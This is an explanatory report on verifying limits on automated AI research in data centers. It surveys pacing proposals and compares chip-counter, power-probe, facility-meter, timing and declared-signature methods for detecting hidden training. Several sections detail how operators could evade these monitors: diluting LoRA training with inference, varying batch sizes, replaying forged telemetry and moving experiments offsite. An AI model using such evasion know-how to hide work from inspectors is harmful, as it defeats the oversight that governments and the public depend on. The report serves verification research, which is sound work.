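# Telling automated AI research apart from ordinary inference in data centers

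## What the inspector has to tell apart

Automated AI research is the use of AI models to improve AI models by proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI companies do this research in data centers, on the same kinds of chips they use to answer customers' questions. Several proposals from 2026 would limit the research without limiting customer services. Such a limit works only if someone outside the company can tell the two apart. The *operator* is the company or state that runs the data center, and the *inspector* is the outside party that checks it.

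A data center might have two halls with the same type of chip running the same AI model. In the first hall, the model serves customers. One has it summarize a contract, and another has it fix bugs in a software project. In the second hall, thousands of copies of the model work for the operator, reading the logs of past experiments, writing training code, starting test runs and choosing what to try next. A limit on automated research would allow everything in the first hall and restrict much of the second, yet the racks look alike and the chips do the same kind of arithmetic. A real site could be harder to inspect, because a single chip can do both kinds of work at once.

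### Training, inference and agents

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to predict text. *Training* is computation that changes the weights. The chips run the model on a batch of examples, measure how wrong its predictions are, work backward to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, adjust the weights, and repeat with the next batch. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange results at nearly every step. *Inference* is running a finished model to produce output, without changing its weights.

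Models process and generate text as *tokens*, which are often fragments of words. Inference has two phases. In *prefill*, the model processes the input. The chip can handle all the input tokens in parallel because they are available from the start, so the speed of its arithmetic limits the speed of this phase. In *decode*, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every new token and does comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed is the limit. Operators partly offset this inefficiency by batching requests from many users, so that one pass through the weights produces a token for each of them. The same batch can contain requests from customers and from the operator's own research staff.

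To continue a text without rereading it, the model keeps intermediate results for every token so far in the *KV cache* (for "keys" and "values", the two sets of numbers that it stores). The cache grows in step with the text. In a common design, its size per token is

2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number,

where the heads are parallel units that look back over earlier text, and the 2 stands for one key and one value. A model with 80 layers, 8 heads that store keys and values, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number needs about a third of a megabyte per token, or roughly 33 gigabytes for a session of 100,000 tokens. Other designs need much less, but in any of them with a cache of this kind a long session takes up more memory than a short one.

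An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop. It reasons about a task, calls a tool such as a code runner, reads the result and continues, sometimes for hours. Each turn of the loop is ordinary inference, with a little prefill for the new material and then more decode. While the tool runs, the chip can serve other users. A *research agent* is an agent whose task is to improve AI models or the methods for making them. By definition, it differs from an agent that fixes a customer's bugs only in its task.

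### The two parts of automated research

The agents' thinking and coding is inference, but the experiments they launch may be training or more inference. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) similarly distinguishes two things a secret data center could do for a forbidden project: run the experiments, and run the AI systems that think through the ideas and write the code.

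Suppose one agent suspects that cleaner examples would make the next model better at mathematics. It writes a filter, briefly trains one small model on the filtered examples and another on the unfiltered ones, and compares their scores. A second agent has an idea about how a finished model should check its own answers. It tests the idea by giving that model a few thousand problems with and without the extra check, which doesn't change the model's weights. An inspector who looked only for training would find the first experiment but miss the second, as well as the reasoning that led to both.

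Reinforcement learning combines inference and training in a single job. The model runs inference to attempt many tasks, and the training program then updates the model to strengthen whatever led to success. Engineers call the attempts rollouts. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) classifies rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and the company's own coding agents.

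Research experiments can also be small enough to miss. Scher cites an earlier estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. An inspector could easily overlook eight chips in a hall of fifty thousand. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and Scher expects researchers who want to advance the state of the art to need bigger tests, which are easier to detect.

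Inference has no such built-in growth. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run, so a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress in algorithms through inference alone. Barnett adds that future developments might blur the present sharp line between training and inference. Even today, finding the large training runs solves only part of the inspector's problem.

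### Four labels

An inspector could sort the work at the site under four labels.

| Label | Do weights change? | Who asks for the work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes | Staff, agents or a paying customer | Any |
| Customer serving | No | Outside users and their agents | Whatever the user wants |
| Research agents | No | The operator's staff or other agents | Better AI models, or better ways to make them |
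| Other internal use | No | The operator's staff or systems | Everything else, such as screening requests for misuse or drafting office documents |

Training, the first label, changes the model's weights, which inference does not do, and this difference tends to show in power draw, memory use and traffic between chips. The other three labels all describe inference and differ in who sent the request and why. Suppose an engineer at a bank and an engineer at the operator send the model the same slow program and ask for a faster version. The chips will do the same work for both. The bank's request is customer serving if its fraud department uses the program, and the operator's request is AI research if its engineer uses the program to train language models.

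Research agents may still behave differently on average, with longer sessions or less variation between day and night. But these differences come from habits of use, which an operator with a reason to hide its research can change.

User and purpose can also point to different labels. A small AI company that buys access to the model and uses it to improve its own models is an outside customer but is also doing AI research. Whoever writes the rule has to decide whether to count it. Dean and Larsen set aside a portion of customer serving that feeds back into capabilities when the company later trains on the conversations, directly or after paraphrasing them. On the day of the conversation, the chips were only serving a customer, so no reading from that day could reveal the later use.

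### Who wants the distinction

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. The letter did not define "pace". In August the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed a definition. Government and industry would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute (computing capacity) out of those activities and into serving customers, building new applications, or research on safety and resilience. IFP warned that without better verification technology, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. At the two-hall site, for example, if nobody can tell the halls apart, an inspector can only enforce a limit that switches off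 both.

In Dean and Larsen's illustration of such a shift, a company without pacing devotes 66% of its compute to capabilities research, the research that makes models able to do more. With pacing, that share falls to 20%, and customers get 51%. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes that the government set minimum shares for outside customers and for safety research, and let companies use the rest for capabilities. A minimum of 100% for customers would amount to a pause on frontier development. All of these schemes need an accurate breakdown of the site's compute by purpose. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic lists compute allocation as one of three things it wants the public to be able to track.

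A different kind of rule restricts which model may do the research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build the next generation of models. In a passage that Lifland (2026) reproduces in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Amodei describes a spectrum from mundane uses that are years old, such as having a model write code to filter data, to a model that builds its own successor with no human involvement or understanding. He would draw the line with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable new model to make later models more capable.

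Anthropic itself has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment and may lengthen it over time, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026). The commitment covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" and does not restrict any other use of the new model. Häggström (2026) quotes the text in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and derides it as far too weak. Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that research can continue during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. To check the 14 days, an inspector would therefore have to establish both that an agent was doing capabilities research and which model it was running.

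In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) call the two kinds of rule compute caps and deployment lags. Under a cap on the share of compute, an inspector can tolerate some mislabeled work as long as the total is about right. Under a lag, even a modest number of research agents on the wrong model is a violation. The inspector also has to count compute under a lag. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research needs verified accounts of compute use, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors.

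Proposals for an international halt would set the strictest requirements for inspectors. Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how governments could check each other's compliance with a ban on frontier AI research that still let companies serve their existing models. Barnett, at the same institute, would permit inference on existing systems unless they are catastrophically dangerous, which includes being able to automate enough AI research to produce a dangerous successor. Once such a model exists, inspectors under Barnett's plan would have to either detect prohibited uses, including AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models.

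### Why the definition decides what chips can show

Scher catalogs 28 verification mechanisms, including a *workload classifier*, a program that labels the kind of work a chip is doing. It would use *telemetry*, the routine readings from a chip or server such as power draw and memory use, and the identity of the organization using the chip. Scher writes that if the rule forbids new training, the classifier can aim to separate training from inference, but warns that most realistic definitions of restricted research "would not be so simple to enforce" by classifying what chips do. Scher bases this warning on an analysis of how AI research works, without experiments. The table of labels supports it, because training is something that happens on the chip, but a ban on research that improves frontier capabilities refers to an intention.

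People who have tried to define capabilities work have found it difficult. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities, even if it also helps safety, and concede that a crisp definition is hard to give. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition: restricting the listed activities must slow AI progress substantially, it must still do so when companies relabel their work to escape the list, and reasonable experts must largely agree on how to apply the definition. They observe that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all three, but they reject this definition because it would leave companies no compute for safety research or outside users. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than let real capabilities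 work through.

That preference helps the inspector a good deal. If a rule treated all internal inference as research unless the operator proved otherwise, the inspector would need to determine whether a request came from outside the company rather than what it was for. Customer records and network traffic are better evidence of a request's origin than of anyone's intentions. However, safety tests and ordinary office work would use up the research allowance, and the operator would have a reason to pass its own agents off as customers. Where the records and traffic don't show where a request came from, the inspector would have to read a sample of the requests themselves.

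### A known site and two kinds of cheater

The inspector knows where the site is, and the operator has agreed to some form of checking. Scher makes the same assumption for monitoring declared chips, and regards secret data centers as the hardest challenge for any ban on research. Finding them is a job for intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, because measurements inside a declared site can't reveal them. An operator that lets inspectors in may still cheat, and how much it can falsify depends on what it controls.

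A cloud tenant rents chips in someone else's data center and controls only its own software. A frontier developer could realistically be in this position, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some of the largest developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies. A tenant can misdescribe its work and change how its programs run so that the readings look different. It has no access to the building's power meters or network switches, and it does not keep the cloud company's billing records. If the cloud company is honest, the inspector can use all of these as independent evidence.

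An operator that controls the whole site can do everything a tenant can, and can also tamper with the sensors, the cabling, and the built-in software through which chips report their telemetry. It can write job logs and customer accounts to match. Against such an operator, the inspector can rely only on equipment that the operator cannot alter unnoticed, or on records that are hard to forge consistently. A detection rate from an experiment in which the cheater could change only its own program therefore applies to tenants. It is at best an upper limit on how well the same test would do against an operator.

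## Screening for training runs with chip counters and power meters

Suppose the rule allows only customer serving in the first hall of the two-hall site. No chip there should then be changing a model's weights, so the inspector can treat any training as a violation without asking who ordered it or why. Searching for training is therefore the natural first check. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) uses "inference-only verification" to mean methods of establishing that monitored chips only run inference on permitted models, and notes growing interest in these methods among people who work on verifying compute.

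A research agent has to train something to test an idea about training, and if it uses a chip in the serving hall, chip counters or power meters may detect the training. The experiments below compare training with inference and other work. None included a research agent, so their results apply to research agents only insofar as the agents launch training jobs.

### How training differs physically

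Each training step has three phases. The forward pass runs the model on a batch of examples, much as prefill does, and is the only phase that inference also uses. The backward pass traces the error back to the weights and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the weights. It moves a lot of data through memory but does little arithmetic, so the chip's power draw briefly dips. When many chips train one model together, their power draw also falls while they exchange results.

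The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training takes about three times as much as a forward pass alone on the same number of tokens. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that no disguise can remove this difference. An evader can shift when energy is used or train less, but cannot update the weights without the backward pass.

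However, a power meter doesn't count tokens, and a chip reading long documents for customers at full speed can work as hard as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training configurations on an H100 chip, and in 101 of them (35%) the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range typical of training. Some prefill work, in which a model processes its input, matched training almost exactly. A single reading of how hard a chip is working isn't enough to tell training from inference, so the detectors below rely on how the readings change over time.

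### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips continuously measure their own condition, and monitoring software can collect these readings without slowing the work down. Rahman and Tajdari used nine of these counters, read once a second: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, the two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip over its link to the host computer. None of them reveals prompts, weights or code.

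The two researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics card to the B200, a data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs (421) used some disguise. Software cut the recordings into short windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 numbers for each, including averages, the strength of any repeating pattern in the power draw, and how quickly the memory filled up. A random forest then labeled each window by taking a vote among 400 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no questions about the numbers.

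On runs held out from the data used to fit it, the forest was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the permitted work, a rate that would produce many false alarms in a large hall. Five-second windows worked nearly as well as longer ones. Rahman and Tajdari also left each type of chip out of the fitting data in turn and tested the forest on that type with undisguised work. Accuracy stayed above 99% for every type. But a forest fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data center chips, so the inspector needs examples from a range of hardware.

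Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds of adversarial testing on the classifier. In each round they devised new ways to disguise training, tried them on the current classifier, and then refitted it with examples of the new disguises. To test how it would handle a kind of disguise it had never seen, they also left out one family of disguises at a time, fitted the classifier to everything else, and tested it on the missing family.

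| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before refitting | Detection after refitting, with the tested disguise left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip looks | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training into inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combinations of earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading disguised training over a server | 71–100% | 100% |
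| 5 | Disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the forest had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. It averaged 95.2% on families left out of its training data, excluding the fifth round, in which the evader could study the inner workings of the round 4 classifier. The 87% figure is for training a whole model while diluting the work with inference. The 43% figure is for low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA produces a weaker signal, and heavy dilution with inference almost completely masks it.

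Training on several chips was much harder to hide, because the exchanges between chips also show up in the readings. Rahman and Tajdari consider the single-chip case much less important, which makes sense if the aim is to stop a frontier training run. It matters more for automated research, because the estimate Scher cites suggests that many useful experiments are small, and an agent could run many first tests on a single chip. An inspector looking for those tests has to rely on the single-chip results. Detection was good on average, and only about 6% of training went undetected when the disguise was new and the evader did not know the classifier. However, training hidden by one simple disguise from the first round went undetected about 41% of the time.

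The experiments also stopped at eight chips, and the evaders used only PyTorch, a standard software library, without writing their own low-level chip programs. The most serious gap for a serving hall is that the inference runs did not include a server answering many users at once, which is nearly all the permitted work in the first hall. Batch sizes on such a server change as requests come and go, so the 3.06% false-positive rate may not hold there.

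### A probe on the power cable

An inspector can also measure the chip's electric current directly. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 25 tasks unrelated to AI and seventeen open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each running inference and three kinds of training. In tests on language models left out of the fitting data, a random forest correctly sorted 97% of the recordings into training, inference and other work.

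The optimizer update was the clearest mark of training. Nearly all the signal lay below 20 kHz. Accuracy was still about 95% when Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the number of readings by a factor of 256, so a slower probe might be enough.

They then made 680 more recordings with four disguises, and tested the forest on each disguise after fitting it to the other three. For three of the disguises, it detected at least 99% of the training. For the fourth, LoRA diluted with inference, it detected between 48% and 88% (a 95% interval across the seventeen models). The optimizer update took up only about 1% of such a recording, so it hardly changed the forest's features, which are calculated over the whole five seconds.

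Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for the dip itself. It measures

depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average of the signal ÷ median of the signal),

where the signal is the strength of the fluctuating current. Steady forward passes give a depth near 0, while the diluted LoRA recordings typically reached about 0.68. The rule relabels a recording as training if the depth exceeds a threshold (0.32 in the main test) and more than half of the power in the dip lies below 10,000 cycles per second, which excludes a chip that has merely gone idle. With this rule, detection rose to at least 98%. That figure is probably optimistic, because Gargiulo and Kulp designed the rule for this very disguise and did not try it against an evader who knew about it. The rule also raised some extra false alarms on recordings that had played no part in setting the threshold.

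The disguises cut the rate at which the chip processed training tokens by 28% to 69%, compared with ordinary training of the whole model. Rahman and Tajdari call slowdowns of this kind unviable at frontier scale, where a run already occupies thousands of chips for months. But a small eight-hour experiment would take between 11 and 26 hours at those rates, which an operator with spare chips might accept.

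The probe study shares the chip-counter study's weakness on customer serving. Its inference recordings contained only prefill-style work, in which the model processes input text, and no decode, in which it generates output. This made inference harder to tell from training in one respect, since prefill resembles training more closely than decode does. But a chip that serves customers switches between prefill and decode as requests arrive, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not record this switching. They also made sure every training recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. If updates came further apart, the inspector would have to record for longer.

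### One meter for the whole building

Fitting a probe to each of fifty thousand chips would be a large undertaking, and Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, expect that real agreements will rarely give inspectors such close access. They study a meter on the power supply to a rack or a whole facility. This meter cannot distinguish the phases on a single chip, but it can detect the regular cycle of a large training run. All the chips compute and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second, and the power draw drops by roughly 30% during each exchange. Inference has no such regular cycle because a server keeps adding new requests to its batch and dropping finished ones.

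The rhythm of a real run wanders, because each step waits for the slowest chip, and chips slow down when they overheat or develop faults. A test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses the signal. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, such a test caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm wandered by about 0.4 cycles per second. They therefore borrowed a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, Viterbi tracking, which can follow a moving frequency. It works on five minutes of readings:

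1. Cut the readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds, and calculate how strong each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second is in each frame.
2. Take the logarithm of each strength and subtract the logarithm of the frame's median strength. The result, *L*, measures how far a frequency stands out.
3. Search for the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total *L* after a penalty for jumping between frequencies.
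4. Report training if the score is higher than the permitted workload produces in 99% of cases.

In symbols, the score is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ],

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the position, in frequency steps, that the path takes in frame j. A training rhythm keeps the score high even as it drifts, because the path can bend to follow it. In the readings from inference, the path only connects random peaks.

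Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so they tested the tracker on simulated power draw. When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the tracker detected at least 96% of them, even with strong drift. The meter can be basic, but it must take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

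Next they simulated eight disguises at a total of 46 settings. The tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step hid a large share of the windows, and the strongest version of this disguise, which they added separately, hid 73% of them. It doesn't slow the chips down at all, but it makes the model learn less from the same work. In a standard approximation, the progress from one optimizer update is proportional to

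B / (B + B_noise),

where B is the size of the batch and B_noise, the gradient noise scale, marks the size beyond which larger batches bring little. Kimpson and colleagues measured a B_noise of about 14, in units of a small fixed batch, and their ordinary training steps had a size of 8. By the formula, a step of size 64 takes eight times as much work and makes only about 2.3 times as much progress. To measure the cost directly, they trained a language model with 30 million weights both normally and in disguise. The strongest disguise needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, the standard measure of prediction error. The other version of the disguise needed 267% more.

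A large training run lasts far longer than one five-minute window, so the inspector can combine evidence from many windows. For each window, Kimpson and colleagues calculated p, roughly the share of simulated windows without the main training run that scored at least as high. They multiplied the values of 1/(2√p) from successive windows and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. An unremarkable window with p = 0.5 multiplies the product by 0.7, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 5. This procedure keeps the chance of a false alarm near 0.1% over the whole observation period. Of 200 runs with the strongest disguise, it flagged 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. It flagged every run with the other version of the disguise within six hours.

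These results apply to a run that dominates the site's power load. The simulation's permitted workload included eight small training and fine-tuning jobs, which together drew a tenth of the peak power, and Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that those jobs would not trigger an alarm. The tracker could still find the main run when its share of the load fell to a fifth. But an experiment on eight chips in a hall of fifty thousand would use 0.016% of the chips. A meter at the building's input can help rule out a large synchronized run, but it is nearly useless for detecting the small experiments that research agents might launch. Meters on individual racks should do better, since eight chips are a sizable part of a rack, though Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

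An alarm indicates a regular rhythm, which can have causes other than training. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations of a model and groups of servers that do only prefill. The power controls on a single A100 chip also produced a rhythm. Batteries or other energy storage between the chips and the meter could hide training by smoothing out its rhythm, and a data center might install them only to protect the electricity grid. The inspector would then need a meter closer to the chips. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the study because Kimpson and colleagues based it on descriptions of serving systems and did not check it against measurements. Finding a rhythm also does not show how much work the chips did. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power readings alone put only a weak limit on hidden computation.

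### Forged readings

Rahman and Tajdari's detection rates assume that the counter readings are genuine. That assumption is reasonable for a tenant in an honest company's data center, but an operator that owns the site could make the monitoring software return made-up readings or, during training, replay old ones recorded during customer serving. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a better classifier would not help.

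Rahman and Tajdari name the protections their method would need against such an operator. The monitoring program must read the counters along a path that the operator's software cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings with a built-in key and tie them to a fresh random number, so that old readings cannot pass as new ones. The system must also verify at startup that the monitoring program is genuine, since a substitute could label everything as inference.

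*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing could work. The chip generates a pair of mathematically linked keys, keeps the private one in a protected module, and gives the inspector the public one before any measurement starts. It signs each measurement with the private key, and the inspector uses the public key to confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since. But a signature cannot show that the meter inside the chip was accurate, and the report lists tampering with meters and protected modules among the likely attacks. The report came out of a workshop and proposes designs without testing them.

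Nvidia already offers a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. For Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, it verifies signed evidence, daily or on demand, that a chip is authentic and that its built-in software and configuration are unaltered. It also monitors the older H100 and H200, but without these signed checks. Nvidia describes signatures for the integrity checks, whereas the power and usage readings come from a program on the host computer. The service is for the chips' owners and users, so an outside inspector would need a different arrangement.

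Inspectors can avoid most of this problem by using their own probe or meter. To deceive them, the operator would then have to change what the chip does rather than just the report. But the inspectors need access to the building, protection against tampering with the probe, and, according to Gargiulo and Kulp, probably a continuous presence on site.

The two kinds of reading can also be checked against each other. Rahman and Tajdari measured a desktop computer's power draw at the wall socket while running 49 workloads on its graphics card. For ordinary AI and scientific work, the whole computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the card's counter reported. Some of the disguises widened the gap to between 180 and 230 watts by keeping the computer's main processor busy. An operator that replayed old counter readings would similarly have to make the site's real power draw match them.

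### Open and secret classifiers

Rahman and Tajdari call their fifth round "a disaster scenario for governance", equivalent to a developer infiltrating the agency, stealing the classifier and designing its training to evade it. A national regulator that monitors companies might be able to keep its classifier secret.

Under a treaty, an evader would normally know how the classifier works without having to steal it. Each state would want to examine a program that could be used to accuse it of cheating, and to make sure that the other side had not built in an exception for its own work. Rival states would therefore probably accept only a classifier that both could study. Kimpson and colleagues already assume that the evader has this knowledge. The operator in their simulations knows the detector, its threshold and the meter's specifications, and lacks only the random noise in the readings.

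If the classifier is open, even the range of 43% to 87% is too favorable to the inspector. The evader in the fifth round studied the classifier from round 4, but Rahman and Tajdari obtained those percentages with a later version, refitted with other disguises of the same type. Against the round 4 version, the best disguise escaped up to 94% of the time. An operator with a copy of the current classifier could test disguises in private until one worked, while the inspector could refit the classifier only after learning of the disguise. Rahman and Tajdari say that more rounds of this kind are needed to find out whether informed evaders can always win, and how much performance they would lose by doing so.

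Even if the method is public, inspectors can keep some details secret, such as which chips they will examine and when. The method can also look for phases that training requires, so that an evader who knows how it works has to make training slower or less effective. That might deter a company that is racing its competitors and doesn't want to double the cost of a large run, but a state determined to break the agreement may be willing to pay more and wait longer.

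### Timing tests for untrusted chips

Sometimes the inspector can trust neither the host computer nor the chip, and cannot attach a probe. For this case, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) propose sending the chip a computing puzzle and timing the answer, in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer arrives late. They tried three kinds of puzzle, which load different parts of the chip: a trial-and-error search that needs a lot of memory, a long chain of calculations that each depend on the one before, and the multiplication of large matrices, which is also the main work of a language model. All three took longer when language models ran on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

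A further test checks what is in the chip's memory. The inspector fills much of the memory with random data, then at unpredictable times asks for a calculation that combines the data with a fresh random number. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection, which delays the answer. On an H100 with 60 gigabytes of such data, the delay exceeded 350 milliseconds. The test hardly slowed other work, but it takes up memory that a model could otherwise use. The continuous puzzles, by contrast, used considerable power and noticeably slowed the language models.

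These methods show that a chip or its memory is in use, but not what it is being used for. Serving customers would cause the same delays as training, so the tests cannot rule out training in the first hall. They would be better suited to checking chips that the operator has declared idle. Monfared and colleagues give no rates of missed violations or false alarms. Their design also allows an identical chip to respond in place of the one under test, which would help an operator with undeclared spares evade the test.

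### What a training screen misses

The technical tools for verification are not ready to deploy today, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey on LessWrong. Even a perfect training detector would miss the thinking and coding done by AI research agents, which is inference. An operator could fill a data center hall with thousands of these agents, and the counters would correctly show that no chip there was training.

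The detector would also miss experiments that leave the weights unchanged, and the operator could run reinforcement learning rollouts in the first hall while chips elsewhere update the weights. Bulk evaluations might set off the facility meter because they have a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues count them among the innocent causes of alarms, but under a limit on automated research, the inspector could be looking for them.

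If the operator is allowed to do some training at the site, for example to adapt models for paying customers, detecting training does not prove a violation. The inspector then needs a declaration of the permitted jobs and a way to check the signatures of the running jobs against it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses this problem.

Finally, agents can run their experiments elsewhere by writing a training program in the first hall, sending it to another data center and reading the results. O'Gara and colleagues list splitting work across sites and cloud companies among the ways to evade monitoring. If a cloud company hosts the experiment, its own screening might detect the training. If the other site is secret, the inspector can look only for the code that leaves the first hall and the results that return, which are a small amount of data among the traffic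 of all the customers.

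## Checking a chip's power signature against declared work

The classifiers in the previous section did worst on disguises missing from their examples, and an operator can always look for a new disguise. An inspector can avoid this problem by having the operator declare all the work its chips do, then looking for departures from the declaration instead of trying to recognize forbidden work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed a check of this kind, a signature check, for treaties between rival states.

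They saw two problems with an ordinary classifier in that setting. The other state may use different models, software or even chips from those in the classifier's examples. It can also slow its training down until the readings resemble those of inference. In Scher and Thiergart's illustration, training uses 40% of a chip's arithmetic capacity and inference uses 20%, so disguised training would take twice the time or twice as many chips. A signature check leaves a cheater fewer ways to pass, because the disguised work has to resemble a particular declared job on those particular chips.

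### From recording to alarm

The procedure has five steps:

1. Record the permitted work. Inspectors get temporary access to the code, confirm that the chips run only declared jobs, and record a signal such as the current each chip draws.
2. Fit a one-class model to the recordings. This is a program that learns what the declared work looks like without examples of anything else.
3. Set a threshold. The model scores new recordings of declared work by how unusual they look, and the inspector places the threshold above most of those scores.
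4. Monitor the chips. The inspectors no longer need the code, and the program flags any signal that scores above the threshold.
5. Investigate alarms. If the operator cannot explain the departure, the inspectors look at the code again. If the operator has introduced a new permitted job, they record it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists responses that an inspector could try, from least to most severe, when the evidence is ambiguous: a request for clarification, focused investigations, more intrusive checks in a limited area, temporary pauses and partial penalties.

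The first step is the most sensitive, since the code and weights may be state secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could live on site with restricted communication until what they have learned is out of date. They also expect the readings to depend very little on content. A model answering questions about sports should look much like the same model answering questions about cybersecurity, so inspectors could make their recordings with harmless prompts rather than sensitive ones. This helps the operator keep its data private, but it would also make it harder for an inspector to recognize AI research.

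### A test on one chip

In November 2026 Kimpson published a test of the idea, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson had found no earlier experiment that checked signatures using signals measured outside the chip. Kimpson clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current over several days while the chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters.

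The declared work consisted of prefill, decode and idling. Prefill and decode need separate recordings because, as *The Cost of Context* (2026) explains, prefill draws a lot of power for a short time and decode draws less over many steps. Kimpson also recorded ordinary training, work unrelated to AI, and training disguised in five ways. Some disguises alternated training with the declared inference or ran it alongside. Others changed the timing of the training or lowered the chip's power limit.

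A program cut the current into five-second windows and described each with 25 numbers, adapted from the ones Gargiulo and Kulp used in their classifier. The numbers describe the pattern of the current but not its overall strength. An isolation forest then scored the windows. This one-class model repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window that ends up alone after only a few splits. Kimpson set the threshold so that 95% of a separate set of declared windows scored below it. During monitoring, a new window began every second, and an alarm started when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

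The forest was given no examples of training, yet the check flagged at least 99.9% of hidden-training windows under every disguise. For a more realistic test, Kimpson inserted 192 episodes of training, each lasting between 5 seconds and 4 minutes and alternating with decode, into a day of recordings. The recording cut four episodes short. The monitor detected the other 188, although 47 of them began while an alarm was already on. The median delay for episodes that set off a new alarm was 3.0 seconds.

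On the same day, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time, with only about 29 minutes of decode and no prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during those 29 minutes, but the test was so short that the true rate during decode could be as high as six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 5,000 alarms an hour in a hall of fifty thousand chips. A stricter alarm rule might help, since the monitor still caught all 188 episodes when Kimpson required all five of five windows to be flagged.

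The margin between permitted and hidden work was thin. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The threshold was 0.629, and the best-hidden training run never scored below 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the recordings used to set the threshold, the threshold varied between 0.545 and 0.641.

An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Work unrelated to AI kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. A run that performed training steps but discarded every update also set it off. An operator could have an innocent explanation, such as forgetting to declare a software change.

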